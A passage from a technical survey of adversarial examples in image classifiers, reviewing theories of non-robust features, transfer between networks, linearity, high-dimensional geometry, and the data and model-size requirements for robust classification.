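Here $g$ is the mapping from an image to the network's features. The finished image $x_r$ got the label of $x$. Anything left over from the random starting image is unrelated to that label, so ideally only the features that the robust network uses remain predictive. The "non-robust" set came from the same procedure with an ordinarily trained network.

They then trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images. They limited the attacker's changes by their $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A limit of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, allows each colour value to change by a little over two of its 256 levels.

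| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robust" set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, "non-robust" set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the "robust" set produced a partly robust network, so whether ordinary training makes a network fragile depends on the data. But every image in that set was created using an adversarially trained network, and training on those images may have transferred some of that network's robustness.

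The robustness gained from training on a "robust" set is also limited. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with maximum-norm budgets. At 8/255, their network trained on a "robust" set had 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. When they used this network to build another training set, the images resembled those of the "non-robust" set. They concluded that robust features consist partly of fragile patterns, and that the network had gone back to using those patterns. If so, the procedure changes how much a network relies on fragile patterns but does not remove them from the data.

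In their other, more striking experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly, within a budget of 0.5, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class. They then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the result usually looks like a normal photograph with an incorrect label. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

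| Label in the training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups of classes |
|---|---|---|
| True label, unaltered image | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Always the next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than the ImageNet ones, because dog breeds make up more than half of the ImageNet classes used. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 is right 10% of the time. In the random version, about one picture in ten kept its true label by chance, so a picture's visible content was almost useless for predicting its label. In the next-class version, every label was wrong. Yet the new networks classified real photographs far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about the true classes, which is hard to explain if they only exploited accidents of the first network.

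In the random version, a perturbation towards "frog" may also slightly strengthen visible frog-like features, and the new network could learn from those. The next-class version rules this out by giving every dog a perturbation towards "frog" and the label "frog", while every frog has the label "horse". A network that learned from visible shapes would call the frogs in the test set horses. Across the test set, the new network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the next label only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%, so without strong fragile patterns the new network did learn from the shapes.

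The experiment does not measure how much of an ordinary network's 95% accuracy depends on fragile patterns, or show that every adversarial example uses them. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, and critics writing in the journal *Distill* soon produced adversarial examples that don't use such patterns.

Other researchers have reproduced the central result. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% and 33.4% in their own CIFAR-10 version. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label version on five collections of small medical images. Networks trained only on relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on microscope images of tissue, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays, where chance is 50%.

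Mouton and colleagues also tested whether the patterns survive blurring, noise, contrast changes and similar damage. On the tissue images, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.55% to 76.08% but raised it on damaged ones from 24.89% to 45.78%. On retinal scans, it lowered clean accuracy from 82.90% to 72.60% and raised accuracy on damaged scans from 27.72% to 60.90%. The pneumonia X-rays were the only exception. The fragile patterns are therefore reliable evidence mainly for images from the same source in the same condition, which makes them shortcuts in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. However, all the damage was artificial, and networks trained on similarly damaged images might have classified them more accurately.

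### Why adversarial examples transfer

If fragile patterns are in the data, different networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network will then reverse it for another that learned the same pattern. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial examples transferred even between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

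Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with five network designs. They trained each on the next-class set they had made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on real photographs. They also trained each design normally and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The designs that learned more from the next-class set were also easier to fool, as expected if both results depend on how many fragile patterns a design shares with ResNet-50. But five designs is a small sample, and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could produce both results for other reasons.

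If vision transformers and ResNets pick up different fragile patterns from the same photographs, the view can explain why perturbations fail to transfer between them. But because the view can explain both transfer and its absence, testing it requires an independent measure of which patterns each network uses. The relabelled-set test provides one in principle.

### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

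If fragile patterns are useful, a network that gives them up should lose accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for two classes whose inputs follow bell curves with opposite means and the same variances. The best classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement averages $\pm1$ with variance 1, and another averages $\pm0.1$ with variance 0.0025. The second predicts the class better because its mean is two standard deviations from zero instead of one. The classifier gives the measurements weights of 1 and 40 and is 98.7% accurate. An attacker who can change the input by a total of 0.2 reduces its accuracy to 9%.

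Adversarial training keeps the means but acts as if each variance $\sigma^2$ were larger:

$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

The term $1/\lambda$ grows with the attacker's budget. When it is 0.1, the two weights are almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.85. Robust accuracy rises to 79%, but accuracy without an attack falls to 86% because the classifier makes little use of its best measurement.

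Real networks show the same trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images when they used the whole training set, but could improve it when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST. Bunzel matched 184 robust models with ordinary ones, and only two of the robust models were more accurate on clean images, both by about 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average loss was 14.0 points for the ten robust models whose exact design had a known accuracy under ordinary training.

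The loss of accuracy from making a classifier robust may be avoidable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest pair differed by 0.212 in the maximum norm, while adversarial changes are usually limited to 0.031. In the other three collections they studied, the smallest distance was also more than twice the limit, once they set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

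Such a gap guarantees that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier chooses the class with the nearest possible member. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the class "cat" and at least $2r$ from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from "cat" and more than $r$ from the rest, so the classifier still chooses "cat". The proof doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' task, because its bell curves overlap and leave no gap between the classes. Their theorem also requires the attacker's budget to be as large as the distance between the two means of each weak feature, and Yang and colleagues argued that real budgets are much smaller than the separation between real classes.

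This refutes the claim that the standard image collections make a trade-off inevitable, at least if their images represent the classes well. It provides little evidence about whether a network could learn the robust classifier. Two images count as at least 0.212 apart if a single colour value differs by that much, which is usually true of two different photographs of cats as well. Constructing the classifier in the proof also requires knowing every possible member of each class. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) points out that even when a straight line can separate two classes, many lines are perfectly accurate but only one may be robust up to the full separation, and finding it requires examples close to the boundary.

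Yang and colleagues blamed current training methods for the loss of accuracy. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images, and under attack the gap was about 50 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed these gaps. Their best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a robust method was 86.43%, still about seven points below ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues' view does not require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness either. They gave an example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one because a fragile feature also helps with classification.

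Fragile patterns may also cause errors on unaltered images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The ordinary network alone classified 10.00% of the images correctly, and the adversarially trained network alone classified another 4.28% correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's errors on the 4.28% to fragile patterns that point to the wrong class. When they blurred away fine detail in those images, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly.

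That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had selected images on which the network scored 0%, so any alteration that changed some of its answers could only raise the score. Two networks will also disagree on some images for reasons unrelated to robustness. When the researchers transplanted the fine detail onto other pictures, the network gave the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. Whatever misled the network worked only in the original picture, unlike the patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images, which a new network could learn and apply to other photographs.

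### What the fragile patterns might be

The term "non-robust feature" describes how a pattern behaves under attack, not what it looks like. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many such features respond to small parts of meaningful things, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of a dataset. They trained networks on relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and tested them on images rebuilt from a robust network's features. If fragile and robust features were unrelated, accuracy on CIFAR-10 should have been about 10%, but it was 21 to 23%. In a stricter version, where each image was relabelled as the next class, accuracy was only 11 to 14%, but they expected unrelated features to push it below 10%. The effect is small, and fragile patterns could also explain it, since Crawford and colleagues found that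 "robust" images still contain them.

People may also perceive some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to images made to fool it, and did well above chance on most of the images. A more basic objection is that the patterns are not features of the images in any general sense, since *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that models that learn without labels could hardly use them.

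Crawford and colleagues tried to separate adversarial examples that use patterns in the data from those that exploit a "bug" in one particular network. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starts. They counted an adversarial example as a bug if it hardly affected the four networks' average output. At a budget of 1/255, about 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had very little effect on the other four. At 8/255, the usual budget, only 0.2% did.

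The two kinds also responded differently to random crops, flips and colour changes. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label 95% of the time, while examples made specifically not to transfer returned to the correct label 86% of the time. The results support Ilyas and colleagues at the perturbation sizes most researchers use. Still, networks with the same design and training method could share a flaw that doesn't come from the data, and in this test it would look like a pattern in the data.

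Crawford and colleagues tried to improve ordinary learning with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that still work well after a slight change. This removed many of the bugs but left the patterns in the data as fragile as before. At 1/255, the share of bugs fell from 64% to 28%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. The average change needed to manipulate patterns in the data stayed at 0.013, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

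Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, accept that perturbations involve useful features but attribute the fragility to how the network represents them. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the overlaps do little harm. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature, and their combined effect may activate the target. On this reading, a new network can learn from relabelled images because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features, and robust networks lose accuracy because reducing the overlap limits how many features they can represent.

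Gorton and Lewis tested whether overlap between features makes networks vulnerable, using small networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more overlap were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, they could neither measure nor change the overlap directly. They found only indirect evidence: a tool for separating overlapping features worked better on robust versions of the network. If overlap is the main cause, a network with enough units could keep all its useful features and still resist attack, whereas adding units would not help in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

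## The view that many small changes add up in high dimensions

In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, the attacker shifted each of 10,000 weak features slightly, and the shifts added up to a wrong answer. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that the combined effect of such small shifts is enough to explain adversarial examples, whatever the features are. They argued that a network responds almost linearly to its inputs, and that an image has so many inputs that invisible changes can add up to a large effect. Later researchers made the stronger claim that in a space with thousands of dimensions, no classifier can keep its errors far from ordinary images.

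### A linear unit with many inputs

Take a unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, giving $w^\top x$. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$, the response changes by $w^\top\eta$. When no input may change by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker does best to raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one, all by the full budget:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w),\qquad w^\top\eta=\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon mn$$

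Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change in the response grows with $n$, even though each pixel still changes by only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, an average weight of 0.01 and the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet picture, the response changes by about 10.5. If the response is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, this turns odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the right class into odds of more than 350 to 1 against it.

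Random changes mostly cancel out. If each input moves up or down by 0.007 at random and all the weights are 0.01 in size, the response typically changes by only 0.027, because the effect grows with the square root of $n$. This is why random noise has little effect, one of the facts that any explanation of adversarial examples has to cover.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that, for an image near a flat class boundary, the chance that random noise of a given size crosses the boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows. They also tested networks that tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. Gradient attacks fooled these networks on about 90% of test images. For each image where an attack succeeded, the researchers tried 2,000 random perturbations. With noise up to twice as large as the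 successful attack, at least one of the 2,000 caused an error on 0.17% of the images. The figure was 2.57% at five times the size and 40.57% at ten times. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was 2.5% at ten times the size.

A classifier can therefore look stable under noise and still be easy to attack. But 40.57% is far too high for a single flat boundary to explain. With 3,072 inputs, noise ten times as long as the distance to such a boundary would cross it less than once in 50 million tries. Real boundaries must bend, or come fairly close to the image in many directions.

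### The evidence for linearity

If linearity is the cause, the simplest linear models should be vulnerable too, and they are. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which is a single weighted sum, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. An attack with a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Softmax regression, the equivalent for all ten digits, had an error of 99.9%, compared with 89.4% for their maxout network, a deeper model built from linear pieces.

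Szegedy and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite, that deep networks might be so nonlinear that tiny pockets of error lie near every image, as rational numbers lie near every real number. To check this, Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image of a digit by increasing amounts along the attack direction and recorded a maxout network's score for each class. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of distances, which is hard to reconcile with tiny pockets.

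A linear response also helps to explain fooling images, because it keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave their MNIST networks random noise and counted any answer with more than 50% confidence as an error. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%, and softmax regression made errors on 59.8%. But much of this noise lay outside the valid range of pixel values, which made it easier to fool the networks than with images a camera could have recorded.

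They concluded that the regular patterns in Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images came from the search method and were not needed to fool a network. That is a fair point about the regularity, but it does not explain why the evolved "starfish" image had the colours of a starfish and the sea.

### Transfer, and a network that is not linear

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by supposing that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. An attack only has to point roughly along that classifier's weights, so one made against one network should cause the others to make the same mistake. Averaging networks should therefore give little protection. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples made against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those made against one member.

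To test the idea, they took examples that fooled the maxout network and gave them to two other models. One was softmax regression. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds to how close an input is to a stored centre $\mu$:

$$p(y=1|x)=\exp\big((x-\mu)^\top\beta\,(x-\mu)\big)$$

The parameters $\beta$ make the exponent negative, so the probability is high only near the centre and falls towards zero everywhere else.

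| Model given the maxout network's adversarial examples | Same wrong answer as maxout | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The linear model agreed with the maxout network much more often than the RBF network did, as the hypothesis predicts. But two models choosing at random among nine wrong digits would agree only 11% of the time, so the RBF network's 54.3% is high for a model that is not supposed to be linear. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that its behaviour has a strong linear component. Part of the agreement could also come from the digits themselves, as Ilyas and colleagues would later argue. The two accounts of transfer are compatible, because learning the same fragile patterns may lead networks to similar weights.

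When the researchers attacked the RBF network directly, it misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence on these mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The attack had moved the digits away from every centre, where the network's confidence is very low. The network also made no errors on the noise images. Its centres work much like Krotov and Hopfield's prototypes. Low confidence did not make the network accurate under attack, though, and the same behaviour made it generalise badly. Deeper models with enough of this behaviour to resist attack had high error even on their training data.

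This is why Goodfellow and colleagues saw a conflict between making networks easy to train and making them hard to fool. They thought that networks are typically vulnerable because programmers prefer nearly linear parts, but that this vulnerability can be avoided. A deep network can in principle give a constant answer around every training image, which a purely linear model can't do.

### Why linearity is not enough

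Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the argument considers only how the attacker's effect grows with the number of inputs. The unit's response to the image itself also grows, if weights and pixel values stay similar. To show this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. The larger images had over 50 times as many inputs, but both classifiers had an error of 2.7%, and fooling either on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

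Whether larger images favor the attacker depends on how well the weights line up with the image. Enlarging a digit repeats each stroke over more pixels, so the extra terms push the response in the same direction as before. If the weights are unrelated to the image, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the response to the image grows only with the square root of $n$ and the attacker gains an advantage as images get larger.

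Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks whose weights are entirely random. Their theorem covers convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step reverses the network's yes-or-no answer. For an image with $d$ inputs, most of them well away from zero, the length of the step is on the order of

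$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}$$

For an ImageNet picture, the change needed to push the network's output past zero is about 0.3% of the length of the image vector, times a constant that depends on the network's design. The proof shows that the output is modest to begin with, that its gradient is not small, and that the gradient barely changes over this distance, so the network is almost linear there.

The theorem requires a fixed number of layers that do not widen much and a smooth activation function, which excludes the common ReLU. The more serious limit is that it applies to random weights, which training changes. A random network has not yet learned to give correct answers, so the theorem shows that these networks are typically fragile before training, but not how training affects that fragility.

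Some attacks make a few large changes instead of many small ones. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argued that an attacker who wants to control the scores of $m$ classes needs to adjust only about $m$ input values, if each can change a lot. On MNIST, changing the same 11 pixels in different ways was enough to make a network classify a digit as any other digit with high confidence. Their analysis lets a pixel take any value, including values that no image file can store.

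### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and give every pixel in the right half equal weight. An attacker who followed these weights from an image in the black class had to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary and white to cross it with high confidence, by which point a person would also classify the image differently.

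They concluded that the boundary's angle matters more than whether it is linear. A natural boundary lies midway between the average images of the two classes, at right angles to the line joining them. If images hardly vary in some other direction, tilting the boundary towards that direction brings it very close to the images but moves few of them to the other side. In one calculation, images had a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the második direction changed the classification of only 0.2% of the images. If the two averages differed only in the first direction, the same tilt would cut their distance from the boundary to less than a sixth of what it was.

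Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin trained classifiers on the 3s and 7s with different strengths of regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting every training example. The boundary was about 4 degrees from its natural angle with strong regularisation and about 83 degrees with weak regularisation. The weakly regularised classifiers made almost no errors on the training digits but more errors on new ones, and their weights looked like random noise. An attack on GoogLeNet also looks like noise, whereas the attacks on Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression were visible and resembled an average 3 minus an average 7.

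The argument that linearity is not enough to cause adversarial examples is convincing, but the argument that overfitting causes them is less convincing. Tanay and Griffin's experiments used only linear classifiers, and Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images show that many of the directions an attacker uses in a deep network help to classify new photographs. Tanay and Griffin also acknowledged that some tilting improves accuracy while making the classifier more vulnerable.

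### When a few errors are close to everything

The stronger claim rests on a fact about high-dimensional space called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, with any direction chosen as north, a random point is typically about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, above or below the equator, so nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. A cap around the north pole that contains just 1% of the surface extends down to a height of about 0.10, so almost every point on the sphere is a short distance from the cap. Any other region of the same area is on average even closer to the rest of the sphere.

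Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to an artificial task. Inputs lie on one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly

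$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. To double the distance, the classifier would have to cut its error to less than two in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million such points and tested it on 20 million more without finding an error. A gradient search that kept every point on its own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Sixty networks of three designs all had their errors about as far away as the theorem permits. In this task, then, adversarial examples follow from a tiny error rate and are not a separate flaw.

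The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and the researchers trained one. They used a simple network whose boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, each of which must be within a certain range for the network to make no errors. Training on unlimited data put all 500 in range. Training on a million points left well over half out of range, but their effects cancelled out on almost every random point, and only an attacker could find points where they added up.

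On MNIST, by contrast, something besides geometry brought a network's errors close to the digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits as a whole. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, though geometry would allow them to be about five times as far away.

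### Limits that hold for every classifier

Other theorems cover perfect classifiers as well, a difference that *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) emphasises. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that images arise as in an image generator, which draws $d$ random numbers from a bell curve and converts them smoothly into a picture. Suppose that changing the numbers by a distance $t$ changes the picture by at most $Lt$. For any classifier that assigns no class to more than half of the pictures, the share of pictures within a distance $\eta$ of a different answer is at least

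$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

At $\eta=2L$ this is 83%. A typical picture has length about $\sqrt d$, so with $L=1$ and $d=10{,}000$, a change of 2% is enough for most pictures. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree share most of these perturbations, which would explain transfer without relying on linearity.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, made no assumption about how images arise. They treated an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within a distance $\epsilon$ of another answer, with probability at least

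$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Here $U$ is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread. If the class is evenly spread, $U=1$, and the probability at a distance of 1 is over 99.9%. The probability at a given distance depends on $U$.

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74. At that distance the formula gives no guarantee once $U$ exceeds about two billion, which is a low limit in 3,072 dimensions. A class would exceed it if its images avoided the top 1% of the range of every colour value, because they would then fill at most $0.99^{3072}$ of the cube, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. Photographs fill far less than that because their neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. In the maximum norm, the formula gives no guarantee at the usual budget even for evenly spread images.

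Shafahi and colleagues were cautious about attributing vulnerability to dimension. They proved that replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels leaves the best possible robustness unchanged, apart from the change of scale. Tanay and Griffin's results with enlarged digits had suggested the same. Shafahi and colleagues then compared enlarged MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs of about the same dimension, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable. They attributed much of the difference to the greater variety of the photographs. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

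### Whether real images meet the conditions

A theorem about every classifier would also apply to human vision, but people are a counterexample because changes that fool a network rarely affect them. Fawzi and colleagues accepted that if human vision is robust, a smooth generator that takes many random numbers as input can't be a correct model of natural images.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what the images would have to be like instead. They proved that if any classifier resists perturbations of length $\epsilon$ on all but a share $\delta$ of inputs, then at least one class has all but a share $\delta$ of its members packed into a volume of at most

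$$C\,e^{-n\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. This is a tiny fraction of the space when $n$ is in the thousands. Conversely, a robust classifier exists if each class occupies its own small region and the regions are far enough apart, as Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest they are in the standard collections.

People clearly resist perturbations designed for networks, but this evidence is limited because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system to find the worst perturbation for them. The theorems also apply to any change of answer, including a correct one made because the picture really has changed, as in some of Bartoldson and colleagues' attacked images. Some loss under attack is unavoidable in this sense, but much less than networks suffer.

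*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for measuring how closely a real collection of images resembles the theorists' spheres, and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) improved it. Both methods search for a region that contains a given small share of the images and has as few other images as possible close enough for an attacker to move into it. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, a classifier whose errors all fell in the region found by the 2021 method would have a robust accuracy above 93%. The region found by the 2019 method gives about 82%. The best network on RobustBench achieves 73.71%.

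Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure is not the main cause of vulnerability on these images. They chose their hypothetical region without regard to the labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the labels are essential for finding the true limit on robustness, which could be lower. Even so, an ordinary network has a robust accuracy of zero, and no known property of the images requires that.

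### How much data a robust classifier needs

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes whose inputs follow bell curves with opposite means, $\theta$ and $-\theta$. They set the noise so that a single training example is enough for 99% accuracy. Robust accuracy requires many more, with the number $n$ growing roughly as

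$$n\approx\epsilon^2\sqrt d$$

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. No training method can do much better.

For example, suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, each with a mean of $+1$ or $-1$ and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple classifier uses one training example as its weights. Its score for a new member of the same class averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost always right. But most of each weight is noise, and the weights have an average magnitude of about 4. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by about 20,000, so the classifier is almost always wrong.

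Averaging 25 examples instead removes most of the noise in the classifier's weights. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, and the classifier is almost always right. In this example, the vulnerability is unavoidable with one training example, but 25 are enough to avoid it.

Real networks show signs of a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified essentially all of its training images correctly under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues later set a record for accuracy under attack, partly by training on extra images from an image generator. On MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was small. Schmidt and colleagues linked this to MNIST's pixels being nearly all black or white, which lets a classifier erase a small perturbation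 by rounding each pixel. They proved that rounding removes the need for extra data when each input feature has only two possible values.

### How large a robust network has to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a similar requirement for the size of the network. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. For a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each, this constant is at least on the order of

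$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ training examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension. A model with 100 times fewer parameters than $nd$ must be at least ten times as steep somewhere as a smooth fit, up to constants.

The theorem assumes that the inputs behave like points on a high-dimensional sphere, or a mixture of several such sets. It also assumes that the labels are partly random and that the model fits some of that randomness. The conclusion may not hold for a model that stops training before that point. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the inputs and finds that about $n$ parameters may then be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a later extension to the losses commonly used for classification.

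Bubeck and Sellke roughly compared the law with real data, an exercise they called highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixels with an estimate of how many directions the images really vary in, between 15 and 150 for MNIST. The law then requires one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy on MNIST had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, they estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion.

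The Lipschitz constant depends only on the network's steepest slope, so a large constant doesn't imply that almost every image has an adversarial example nearby. The law gives a minimum size for a robust network, but it doesn't guarantee that training a network of that size will make it robust. Even where its assumptions hold, it makes vulnerability unavoidable only for networks below that size.

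## Whether the weakness lies in the data or in the training

A network can be large enough to be robust and still be vulnerable after training. If photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, then any method that rewards only accuracy will lead a network to use them, and fixing the vulnerability requires changing the data or the training objective. The opposing view is that ordinary training misses robust solutions that fit the same data equally well. The strongest support for this view comes from theorems about small networks, for which one can write down a robust solution and prove that training does not find it.

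### Small weights and fragile networks

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies networks with two layers. Each neuron in the first layer adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second layer adds some of these outputs and subtracts the others, and the sign of the total determines the predicted class.

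The training examples have $d$ inputs each, a length of $\sqrt d$, and directions nearly at right angles to each other. A robust network for such data gives each example its own neuron, with a negative bias that keeps it at zero for all the others. To change an answer, an attacker then needs a perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of $\sqrt d$, which is on the same scale as the distance between examples.

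Training leads elsewhere because of what happens once the network classifies every training example correctly. The usual loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training goes on enlarging them, and only their proportions settle. Earlier theorems had established that the proportions approach those of a solution to

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i$$

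or at least of a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for a solution. Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases, and $f_\theta$ for the network's output. Training therefore favours small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In a linear classifier, this is good for robustness, because it puts the boundary as far as possible from the examples. Vardi and colleagues proved that in a two-layer network it can have the opposite effect.

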